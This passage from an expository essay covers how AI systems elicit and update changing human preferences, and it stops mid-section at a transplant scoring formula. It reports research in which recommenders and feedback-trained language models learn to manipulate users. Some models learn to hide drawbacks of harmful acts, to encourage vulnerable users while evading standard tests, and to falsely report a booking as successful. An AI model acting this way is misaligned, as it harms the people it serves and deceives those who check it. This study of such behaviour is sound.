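A system can also update its preferences a little after every choice. The simplest method is a running average:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest observation

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the system discounts old data. Suppose the woman's interest in vegetarian food, on a scale of 0 to 100, rises by one point a week, and her shopping each week indicates that interest with a typical random error of 10 points.

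| α | Typical error from noise | Lag behind her real preference | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Of these values, 0.3 is best. But if her interest were constant, there would be no lag and 0.1 would be best. The system needs an estimate of how much of the variation is noise before it can set a good rate of forgetting.

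*PREFER* (2026) reports a similar lag in a system that summarizes product reviews and learns from feedback which aspects of a product a user cares about. When a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, two versions of the system followed the change with a delay. The version that added some randomness to its selection of review passages recovered better. A system that shows only what it predicts the user will like gets little evidence about anything else, so it may miss a new interest. A grocery system that never offered its customer anything new could miss a change for the same reason.

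Some of the things the system tries during such exploration will be unwelcome. *PEARL* (2026) tested when exploration is worthwhile. In its simulation, 75 per cent of users changed their preferences quickly over the first three of ten rounds and then kept the new ones. Its method explored more while preferences were changing. By the tenth round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a method that always chose what seemed best at the time.

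The researchers did not test preferences that keep changing, which they considered unrealistic. The omission matters because exploration helps only if the system has time to use what it learns. Someone whose tastes kept changing would still go through the experiments but benefit less from them.

A system may need to update its estimates of some of a person's preferences faster than others. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 records of how individual users' interest in a category changed over time, drawn from a million real interactions with online platforms. Users kept returning to the category in 77 per cent of the records, while interest was growing in 8 per cent and fading in 13 per cent. If the system forgot old data quickly for every preference, its estimates for the stable majority would be less accurate, but if it always forgot slowly, it would lag behind changes in the rest. However,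 these are records of attention, which can fade for reasons other than a change in preference, such as when someone stops looking at prams because they have bought one.

### Asking again about only part of the model

When the system asks again, it shouldn't have to repeat the whole interview. Lenz and Schoop, in *Assessment of Multi-Criteria Preference Measurement Methods for a Dynamic Environment*, considered what this requires, using negotiations as their main example. Negotiators have to state their preferences before they start, but then new issues come up, others drop out, and they learn more about what they want. A suitable method must let them add or remove an attribute without disturbing preferences that are still valid, and change an existing preference with little effort.

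Lenz and Schoop compared six methods and judged Adaptive Self-Explication the best to develop further. In this method, the person rates the possible levels of each attribute, ranks the attributes by importance, and then compares pairs of attributes, which the program chooses for the information they will provide.

Keeney's multiplicative function would also allow partial updates. Suppose the grocery system has a function with ten attributes, built from about fifty answers, and the woman now has a baby who wakes whenever the doorbell rings. Quiet delivery becomes an eleventh attribute. If her old trade-offs still hold, adding it takes about six answers: four for its curve, one to compare it with an existing attribute, and one to set the overall size of the scaling constants. If the baby has also made her care more about punctuality and less about price, she has to answer the questions about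 those trade-offs again too, and the system can detect this change only by checking.

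## What happens when the system changes the preferences it serves?

The schedules for asking again are based on the assumption that the grocery system does not affect how fast the woman's preferences change. But after months of receiving tea as a substitute, she can come to prefer it. If the system then asks her again, she will accurately report a preference that the system produced.

### A reward function that can move

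Engineers usually use a Markov decision process to describe a machine that acts step by step. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that never changes. The machine looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over its horizon, the number of steps counted in that total.

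Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a quantity θ for the person's state of mind. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and an action can alter θ as well as the world:

Pr(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, including beliefs and moods, because the usual methods of learning rewards from people cannot separate these from preferences. The model therefore treats learning a fact the same way as a change in basic preferences.

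A single step can now have several scores, because the person might rate it differently before and after a change of mind. The designer therefore has to choose which preferences to use to score each step, unless one policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. A fixed function can include the person's current preferences, θ, in its description of the outcomes, but the designer still has to make this choice.

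### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he believes them at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary views. These are his scores for one step:

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Unpersuaded | 10 | −100 |
| Persuaded | −100 | 100 |

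Each row applies to every step, including steps when Bob is in the other state of mind. While he is unpersuaded, he wants the system never to show him such material, even if he later comes to believe it.

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. He rates the first conspiracy theory at −100 and every later one at +100. Over H steps, influencing him throughout scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), and doing nothing scores 10 × H.

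| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

In one example, a system is rewarded at each step according to the preferences its user, Bob, has at that step. For any horizon above two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period have nearly the same objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

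A designer could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences, as a fixed model does. If he starts unpersuaded, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already persuaded when the designer recorded his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to persuade him again if he happens to return to his ordinary views. This is lock-in, which means holding a person to preferences recorded earlier or steering them back to those preferences. Asking Bob again what he wants may not end the lock-in, because while he is persuaded he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

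Scoring everything by the preferences Bob ends up with is even worse. Even over a single step, influencing him then scores 100, because he rates it by his new preferences, while doing nothing scores only 10.

### How a fixed goal can change the person who set it

A system that serves only the initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to take up the life of a poet, but he would then come to dislike it.

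The best policy under Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. He then rates his life at −10 a step, but the system continues because it does not count his current rating. The system has changed Derek's own preferences, while the stored ones have stayed the same.

In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. A system can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. The result scores a perfect 0 under his initial preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he is anxious and still drinks less than he aims for.

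Asking more often helps only partly. Suppose the system asks Derek what he wants at every step and plans as though his answer will last. It still pushes him into poetry, and stops encouraging him only once he dislikes life as a poet. Each answer is up to date, but it doesn't show that acting on it will change the next one.

### When influence is part of every best plan

Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it makes any path their preferences could take more or less likely than doing nothing would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

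This definition does not require any intention to influence, or even a reward for it. For example, if the cheapest way to fill the woman's orders happens to change her tastes, the objective of keeping costs low creates an influence incentive.

They also prove a theorem for settings with a finite number of states, no randomness, and two possible sets of preferences, where the system can switch the person from the first set to the second but not back. The system scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. If it can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without switching, then for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the switch.

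The reason is that the loss from changing someone is limited while the gain continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grocery system loses 60 in returned orders while getting the woman used to tea, and then earns an extra 0.5 a week. It is 34 worse off after one year but 18 better off after three. A system that runs for years can therefore gain from influencing people in cases where a system that makes a single recommendation would not. The theorem describes the best policy, though, and training may fail to find it.

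### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Engineers could respond by making the system consider only the next step. Bob would then be safe as long as he started unpersuaded, and the system couldn't plan a ten-step effort to change someone. But some influence, such as clickbait, earns the system reward immediately and does its damage later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who trusts a site rates ordinary news at 5 and a clickbait headline at 8, but after falling for the clickbait rates everything at 1. A system that considers one step chooses clickbait, because 8 beats 5. A system that considers two steps does better by showing news first, because even if it shows news again, the total of 5 + 5 = 10 beats 8 + 1 = 9. Here the longer horizon protects the user, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

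A longer horizon could also make other kinds of influence worthwhile for the system. If the horizon is long enough to reveal the drawbacks of clickbait, it may also be long enough for the system to benefit from making the user addicted. No single horizon removes both risks, so a designer has to know which kinds of influence are possible in the application and how long each takes to benefit the system.

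### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of scoring a policy, including the three already applied to Bob. "Inaction" in the table means the policy that always does nothing.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards moving the person to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
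| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence can pay even with a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Causes lock-in, and can push people like Derek away from the recorded preferences and leave them unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step under inaction | Gives no credit for improving on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
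| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but only policies that leave preferences to develop as under inaction are allowed | Rules out helpful influence and often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
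| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Unambiguous desirability (UD) requires that no possible version of the person would prefer that the system had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system picks one that cannot be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another.

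Bob's case shows why the two most cautious rules so often stop the system from acting. Showing him a conspiracy theory changes his mind, so the constrained objective forbids it. ParetoUD also forbids it, because each showing is worth 110 less than inaction under the preferences he has when unpersuaded. In the researchers' five examples, the constrained objective led to inaction every time and ParetoUD led to it four times.

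The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of possible sets of preferences grows. If each set independently had a 90 per cent chance of favouring a policy over inaction, the chance that every set favoured it would be 35 per cent with ten sets and 0.5 per cent with fifty. A person's preferences can change in more ways over three years than over an afternoon, so the requirement is most restrictive for the systems that run longest.

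Doing nothing may also be a poor result. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no general formula that uses only the scores can do both. The same difficulty arose with the excited holidaymaker and the man listening to the hawkers.

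### How much depends on the examples

The researchers chose Bob's numbers, and someone who really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist might rate the first step far below −100. A lower score would only delay the problem, since at −1,000 influencing Bob would become worthwhile at 13 steps instead of three. Bob could prevent it by making his objection grow with the horizon. But if he may adjust his scores to get his way before he is persuaded, he may also do so afterwards, and neither version of him would have a reason to stop.

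The sceptic can also object that adding the scores of persuaded and unpersuaded Bob assumes a common scale, as the dinner calculation did for the woman's present and future tastes. This objection counts more against the real-time objective than against the example, because anyone defending that objective has to explain how to compare the two scores.

Small examples like these prove that an objective can fail, but they don't show that it often will. They also assume that the designer knows every set of preferences a person could have and what causes each change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because choosing an objective remains difficult even with perfect information. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems find and use opportunities to change people's preferences.

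### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can observe preferences directly in simulated users, which they can't do with real people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each simulated user's taste as a point on a circle. Users' tastes move towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users also choose less randomly when their tastes are near either of two points on the circle, so a recommender could score higher by moving them there.

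The researchers trained one recommender to consider only the next choice and another to maximize engagement over a long horizon. They also trained versions of both with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table gives each system's total score by three standards. "Natural" preferences are those the users would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

| Recommender | By preferences at each step | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
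|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. It drove users' preferences strongly towards one region of the circle. Even the system that considered only the next choice did this, though less strongly.

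The penalized systems optimized the sum of the three columns, so their better scores in the last two are expected. The more informative result is that the penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that would matter to a company that sells advertising.

A real company could not observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded histories of choices. The model correctly ranked a penalized system above an unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized system's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so someone using it to check the system before release would have seriously underestimated the harm. The researchers also deliberately chose a simulated setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentives to manipulate users, and they note that not every real setting has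 this property.

Language models raise a similar problem when developers train them on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. As with Bob, the model earned a better score later by first changing the person.

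In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This maximizes the average rating because it doesn't lower ratings from the other 98 per cent. It also makes the behaviour hard to detect, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

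The remedies worked unevenly. Adding standard safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings. But where a booking tool kept failing, the trained model stopped falsely telling users that the booking had succeeded and learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

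All this happened with horizons of one or two steps, which is more evidence that a short horizon gives limited protection. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found little extra harm, but they attribute this to unstable training. Their experiments measure what models learn to do but don't test whether this changes real people's preferences. The simulated users were also vulnerable because the researchers wrote them that way.

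### Studies with real people

Studies published in 2026 measured changes in people. The longest, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI, and separately whether they would choose to do so with a human.

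| Topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across the whole sample, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The contrast between topics is the strongest evidence, because a general trend towards AI during that month should have affected all three groups. The groups started further apart than random assignment would usually leave them, which calls for some caution, although the analysis adjusted for people's first answers. The study also relied on what people said they would do, not on whom they later turned to.

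Shorter experiments by the same researchers suggest how the change happens. Participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. People who had first wanted a human found AI much more supportive than they had expected.

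Much of this could be factual learning, as when the fruit buyer first tried a banana, and a fixed utility function can allow for that. But if a month of conversations made people less willing to put up with the awkwardness of confiding in a friend, their preferences themselves would have changed. The survey questions cannot distinguish factual learning from a change in preferences.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether discussing a dilemma with a chatbot changes people's values. They had 200 American adults write advice on other people's dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values, while the others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations.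 Those who talked to a chatbot then gave personal interests, such as their own success, more priority relative to social ones than those who read the text. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the third dilemma.

When someone's values shift temporarily by this much, a system that re-elicits them at the end of a conversation may store an answer that no longer holds by the next task, so it would do better to wait.

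Deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot told to shift their ratings. When it argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed, and people found the two chatbots about equally convincing.

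However, the ratings could have shifted without the chatbot's influence. The chatbot argued for leniency when a first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so its arguments favoured the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check, because first ratings there averaged 5.6, already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction of the chatbot's arguments at random would have been a cleaner test.

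None of these studies lasted longer than a month, and none compared a system whose training rewarded changing people with one whose training did not. They show that conversations with AI can change people's answers. The claim that a system running for years would learn to change those answers to raise its own score rests so far on theory and simulations.

### What counts as doing nothing

The definition of influence and several of the eight objectives depend on knowing how the person would have changed without the system. For the grocery system, "doing nothing" could mean sending no food, repeating last week's order, or always sending the cheapest drink. Replacing coffee with tea is influence if the baseline is last week's order. But if the baseline is the cheapest drink, which is tea, then sending tea counts as doing nothing and sending coffee influences her.

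For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks items by users' votes would probably show it, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. In the recommender experiment, the ideal baseline was a user with access to all content and full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers used random recommendations, which also affected the simulated users' tastes.

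The studies of real people have a similar gap. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, everyone in the control group read text written by AI, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading but leaves open how much AI adds to thinking alone. The 28-day study had no group that went without AI.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research on constructed preferences to argue that asking people about their preferences is an intervention. If so, a strict rule against influence would forbid the system from checking whether its model is out of date. They propose that designers regulate how preferences develop, so that changes are coherent and free of manipulation, and the person would endorse them on reflection. This avoids treating all influence as harmful, but somebody still has to judge which changes meet those standards.

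A company could measure part of the effect by withholding substitutions from a random group of customers and comparing their tastes with everyone else's after a year. That would show how much the substitutions increased customers' liking for tea on average, but not whether this woman would have gone off coffee anyway.

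## Whose preferences count when earlier and later ones disagree?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. Carroll and colleagues, who devised this case, ask whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her present one.

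Even perfect elicitation would not settle which instruction the assistant should follow, because Alice meant each one when she gave it. Philosophers have mostly asked how a person should choose for herself when she knows her values have changed or will change.

### Binding a later self

Alice's first instruction is a self-binding contract, in which a person asks someone else to disregard what she says later. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a reason to honour some of these contracts. In his example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that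 if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thinks the wife might well consider her promise still binding. Normally, anyone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit holds that what matters in a person's survival is connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character between different times, and that these links vary in strength. If they are weak enough, the wife can regard her husband as only a later self of the man she married, who received her promise and is no longer there to release her from it.

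Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse for the simpler reason that addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. Parfit says most of us believe that a person whose judgment is not clouded can always waive a promise made to them, whatever its content.

If Alice asks for fast food at midnight after a bad day, the assistant can refuse for the same reason as the smoker's friend. If she has thought about it for a month and decided she would rather enjoy her meals, that reason no longer applies, and a new attitude to fast food hardly makes her a different person. She could have prepared for both cases by asking the assistant to refuse for two days, since most cravings would pass in that time, and then comply if she still wanted the food.

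Parfit's argument also makes self-binding harder to justify. The more a later self resembles a different person, the less right the earlier self seems to have to decide for her. If the later Alice really were someone else, the earlier Alice would have no more right to choose her dinner than to choose a neighbour's. Parfit finds it plausible that someone who makes a promise can bind only their present self.

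### Following the present self

The assistant could instead do whatever Alice wants now. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends this rule for people choosing for themselves, arguing that they should maximize expected utility according to their present beliefs and utilities. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. The present Alice is also the one who will eat the meal or go without it.

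*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes cases where this rule seems too narrow. If Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, the scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then. If only his present taste for excitement counted, he should pay. A defender of the rule can reply that Erik also wants his older self to be happy, so his present preferences already include concern for his later ones. But not everyone has that concern, as with the young Russian who wanted to thwart the man he might become.

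Past preferences may count too. Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with friends to practise and to study for a job that would support her. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. Her earlier self's sacrifices helped her get a university place. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give some weight to what that self wanted, just as a granddaughter might give weight to the wishes of a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her. Similarly, if Alice is healthy enough to enjoy fast food because she dieted strictly for a year, she may owe something to the self who dieted.

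It can also be hard to tell what someone currently values. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suggests that Bill still values facing death without religion, but that terror has broken the usual link between his values and his actions. Brenda, also an atheist, returns day after day to look at Michelangelo's *Pietà* and comes to believe in God, so her values have changed. On her way home, she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. An assistant that received only the two requests could not tell which person's values had changed.

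### Trusting the later self

A third possibility is to let the person who has experienced the results decide. After six months, Alice knows what the diet is like, whereas she could only guess when she gave the first instruction. If her experience has corrected a mistaken forecast, her later judgment is better informed, and a good utility function would take that into account.

But people often come to prefer whatever happened to them. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's examples, wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Yet if she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't. Her future gladness is a bad reason to become pregnant now, especially since she would be just as glad of the other child if she waited.

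Other choices lead to regret either way. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist describes someone deciding whether to marry who knows that, whichever they choose, they will come to prefer the alternative. A rule that said to do what the later self will approve of would reject both options. Pettigrew instead compares how much the person would value each life while living it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would rate the two lives as follows:

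| If the person | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| marries | 6 | 8 |
| stays single | 5 | 3 |

In each row the person prefers the life they don't have. But the married person rates the life they have at 6 and the single person rates theirs at 3, so someone with no present preference should marry. The ratings of the life not lived are irrelevant, and so is Deborah's later gladness that she did not have a different child.

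### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew's own solution counts all of a person's selves. It treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, rather like a university, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self uses its own beliefs about what is likely to happen, but values each outcome by

U(outcome) = Σ (weight of a self) × (utility of the outcome to that self)

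where the weights add up to 1. Suppose Alice's two selves rate the assistant's options like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Earlier Alice | Later Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses | 6 | −2 |
| Assistant complies | −5 | 4 |

If the earlier Alice has weight w and the later one has 1 − w, then

U(refuse) = 6w − 2(1 − w) = 8w − 2

U(comply) = −5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 9w

Refusing is better when w is above 6/17, or about 0.35. With equal weights, refusing is worth 2 and complying is worth −0.5. The earlier Alice prevails here because the choice matters more to her. Her two ratings differ by 11 points, while the later Alice's differ by 6.

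The result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew does not think rationality alone determines them. Following Parfit, Pettigrew bases them on how closely each self is connected to the present one. A self can count for more because it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, shares many memories and beliefs with it, or has similar values.

Similar values matter because equal weights would reward people for learning to like whatever they have. Suppose a woman can campaign against oppression in her society or train herself to accept it. Campaigning is worth 3 to each of her past, present and future selves, for a total of 9. Acceptance is worth 2 each to her past and present selves but 6 to her future self, who approves of the oppression, for a total of 10. With equal weights, she should learn to accept it. Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable and avoids it by giving less weight to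 selves whose values differ more from her present ones.

An assistant has to decide which self is the present one. The earlier Alice is present when she gives the first instruction, and the later Alice is present when she asks for fast food. Suppose each gives herself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Then w is 0.7 by the earlier Alice's weights, so the assistant should refuse, but 0.3 by the later Alice's, so it should comply. If each gave herself 0.6 instead, w would be 0.6 or 0.4, and the assistant should refuse in either case. Weighting can therefore resolve the disagreement if each self gives the other enough weight, but otherwise the assistant still gets a different answer depending on whose weights it uses.

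Pettigrew accepts that a person's weights may change over time, even though someone could profit from the resulting reversals, as the dealer did from the stamp collector's inconsistent preferences. Changing weights may be acceptable for a person who always chooses as her present self. But Alice's assistant is not one of her selves, so somebody has to tell it which self's weights to use.

### Comparing the scores

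The threshold of 0.35 also assumes that both Alices use the same scale. If the later Alice's ratings were doubled, the threshold would rise to 0.52, and if they were halved, it would fall to 0.21. Boutilier proposed a common scale on which the best outcome is equally good, and the worst equally bad, for every taste. Pettigrew gives a further reason to reject this, using the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more and more horrible tortures. Each becomes his new worst outcome, with a utility of 0, and other outcomes move up the scale. Lemon ice cream therefore gets a higher utility, though he likes it no more than before.

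A better starting point is a difference in preference that has stayed the same. If Alice has always preferred window seats to aisle seats by the same margin, that margin can serve as the unit for both selves' ratings. A shared unit is enough for the fast-food decision because the later Alice exists whatever the assistant does, so adding 10 to both of her ratings would raise the value of both options equally.

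When the assistant's choice determines which later Alice will exist, the possible Alices' ratings need a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose one option leads to an Alice who still worries about her health and the other to an Alice who doesn't. Adding 10 to all the carefree Alice's ratings would then raise the value of only one option. Pettigrew suggests that a person might set a common zero by comparing how much a life's value has changed for her with the difference in value between two lives. For example, Alice might judge that a life of healthy eating has lost as much value for her as the difference she used to see between two other lives. Two such judgments fix both the unit and the zero, but they require her to remember accurately how much she once valued things.

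### Changes that cannot be imagined beforehand

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes cannot assign utilities to their options. Some experiences change what a person cares about most, and she cannot know what they are like until she has them. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Paul argues that someone without children cannot assign a utility to being a parent because she cannot imagine what it would be like for her, and statistics about other parents are too coarse to tell her. Paul advises her to ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like.

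One reply is that people can learn how good an experience is from others who have had it, without knowing what it feels like. On this view, she can average the ratings of parents like her, much as the fruit buyer averaged the possible values of a banana she had never tried. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli reply that the unknown part may not affect the decision. Suppose that the feeling of being a parent accounts for a quarter of her decision, and that everything else favours having a child by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the worst possible experience could then reduce that advantage by only 0.25, which would not change the decision.

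These replies show that Paul's problem need not prevent a rational choice. An assistant could draw on the experiences of far more people than Alice could ask, but it would still have to judge which of them she resembles. If she cannot imagine the change she faces, the assistant could not check that judgment by asking her.

### Judging how the change came about

These positions all take each self's preferences as given, however they arose. Another approach is to ask whether the change was legitimate. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared slightly more about fun. He can spend more time with his friend Gail, whose balance of the two he admires, and he expects her to influence him. The change seems harmless because he wants it and understands how it will happen.

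Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with a case where the assistant's influence on her is less innocent. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. The earlier Alice might be horrified and call this manipulation.

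Could a test of legitimacy detect it? Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should pursue a person's well-being only in ways that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** it does not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she does not strongly wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
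- **Bounded influence:** her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it does not make her factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

The contented Alice would easily pass the test of reflective endorsement, because Kanwal and Tran apply it using her preferences at the end of the period, which the assistant has shaped. More effective manipulation would therefore produce a better result on the test. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the same problem in 2019 for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. As Pettigrew describes their concern, people may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values.

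The contented Alice also does well on inner coherence, because she is no longer torn between fast food and her health. Epistemic integrity would rule out an assistant that falsely told her that her diet was harmless. But an assistant could change the subject whenever she mentioned her health, and she might gradually stop caring about it without believing anything new. Empowerment might help, since illness would eventually reduce her options, but it applies only when the system is unsure of her preferences, and the assistant may be quite sure that she wants fast food.

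The limit on influence is therefore the main protection, but it restricts how far Alice's preferences move whether the cause is a good argument or a trick. A limit strict enough to stop the assistant from making her careless about her health could also stop another assistant from teaching her to enjoy vegetables. The limit also compares average preferences, so an assistant that was equally likely to make her obsessive or careless could appear to have no influence.

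Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline for designers to choose, and suggest that teaching software might use a human tutor as its baseline. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. They describe the five conditions as one possible set, based on value judgments that others could dispute.

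A designer could also require the earlier self to approve of the change. This rule would allow Giang's friendship with Gail but not the soothing of Alice. It would also forbid changes that people would once have resisted but are now grateful for, such as losing a prejudice. The rule comes close to the strictest of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, which often left the system no option but to do nothing.

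Another option is to tell the contented Alice what the assistant did and why, and then ask her again. If she objects, her earlier approval depended on not knowing. Aethelred, who watched his financial planner change his mind, would pass this test. The test would expose some manipulation that the five conditions miss, but not all of it, because someone who no longer cares about her health may not mind how she stopped caring. The two-day delay that would protect Alice from a craving would not help either, because she would be just as contented when it ended. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

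## How have elicited models fared in systems that run for years?

While Alice's assistant has to weigh two versions of one person, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donor organs in the United States, had to build one scoring function from the judgments of many people. Since March 2023, a computer has used that function to rank candidates for each donor's lungs, which determines who gets the first offer. Doctors can decline an offer, and the organizations that place organs sometimes skip names on the list.

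### Weights for donor lungs

The formula is

score = Σ weight × rating

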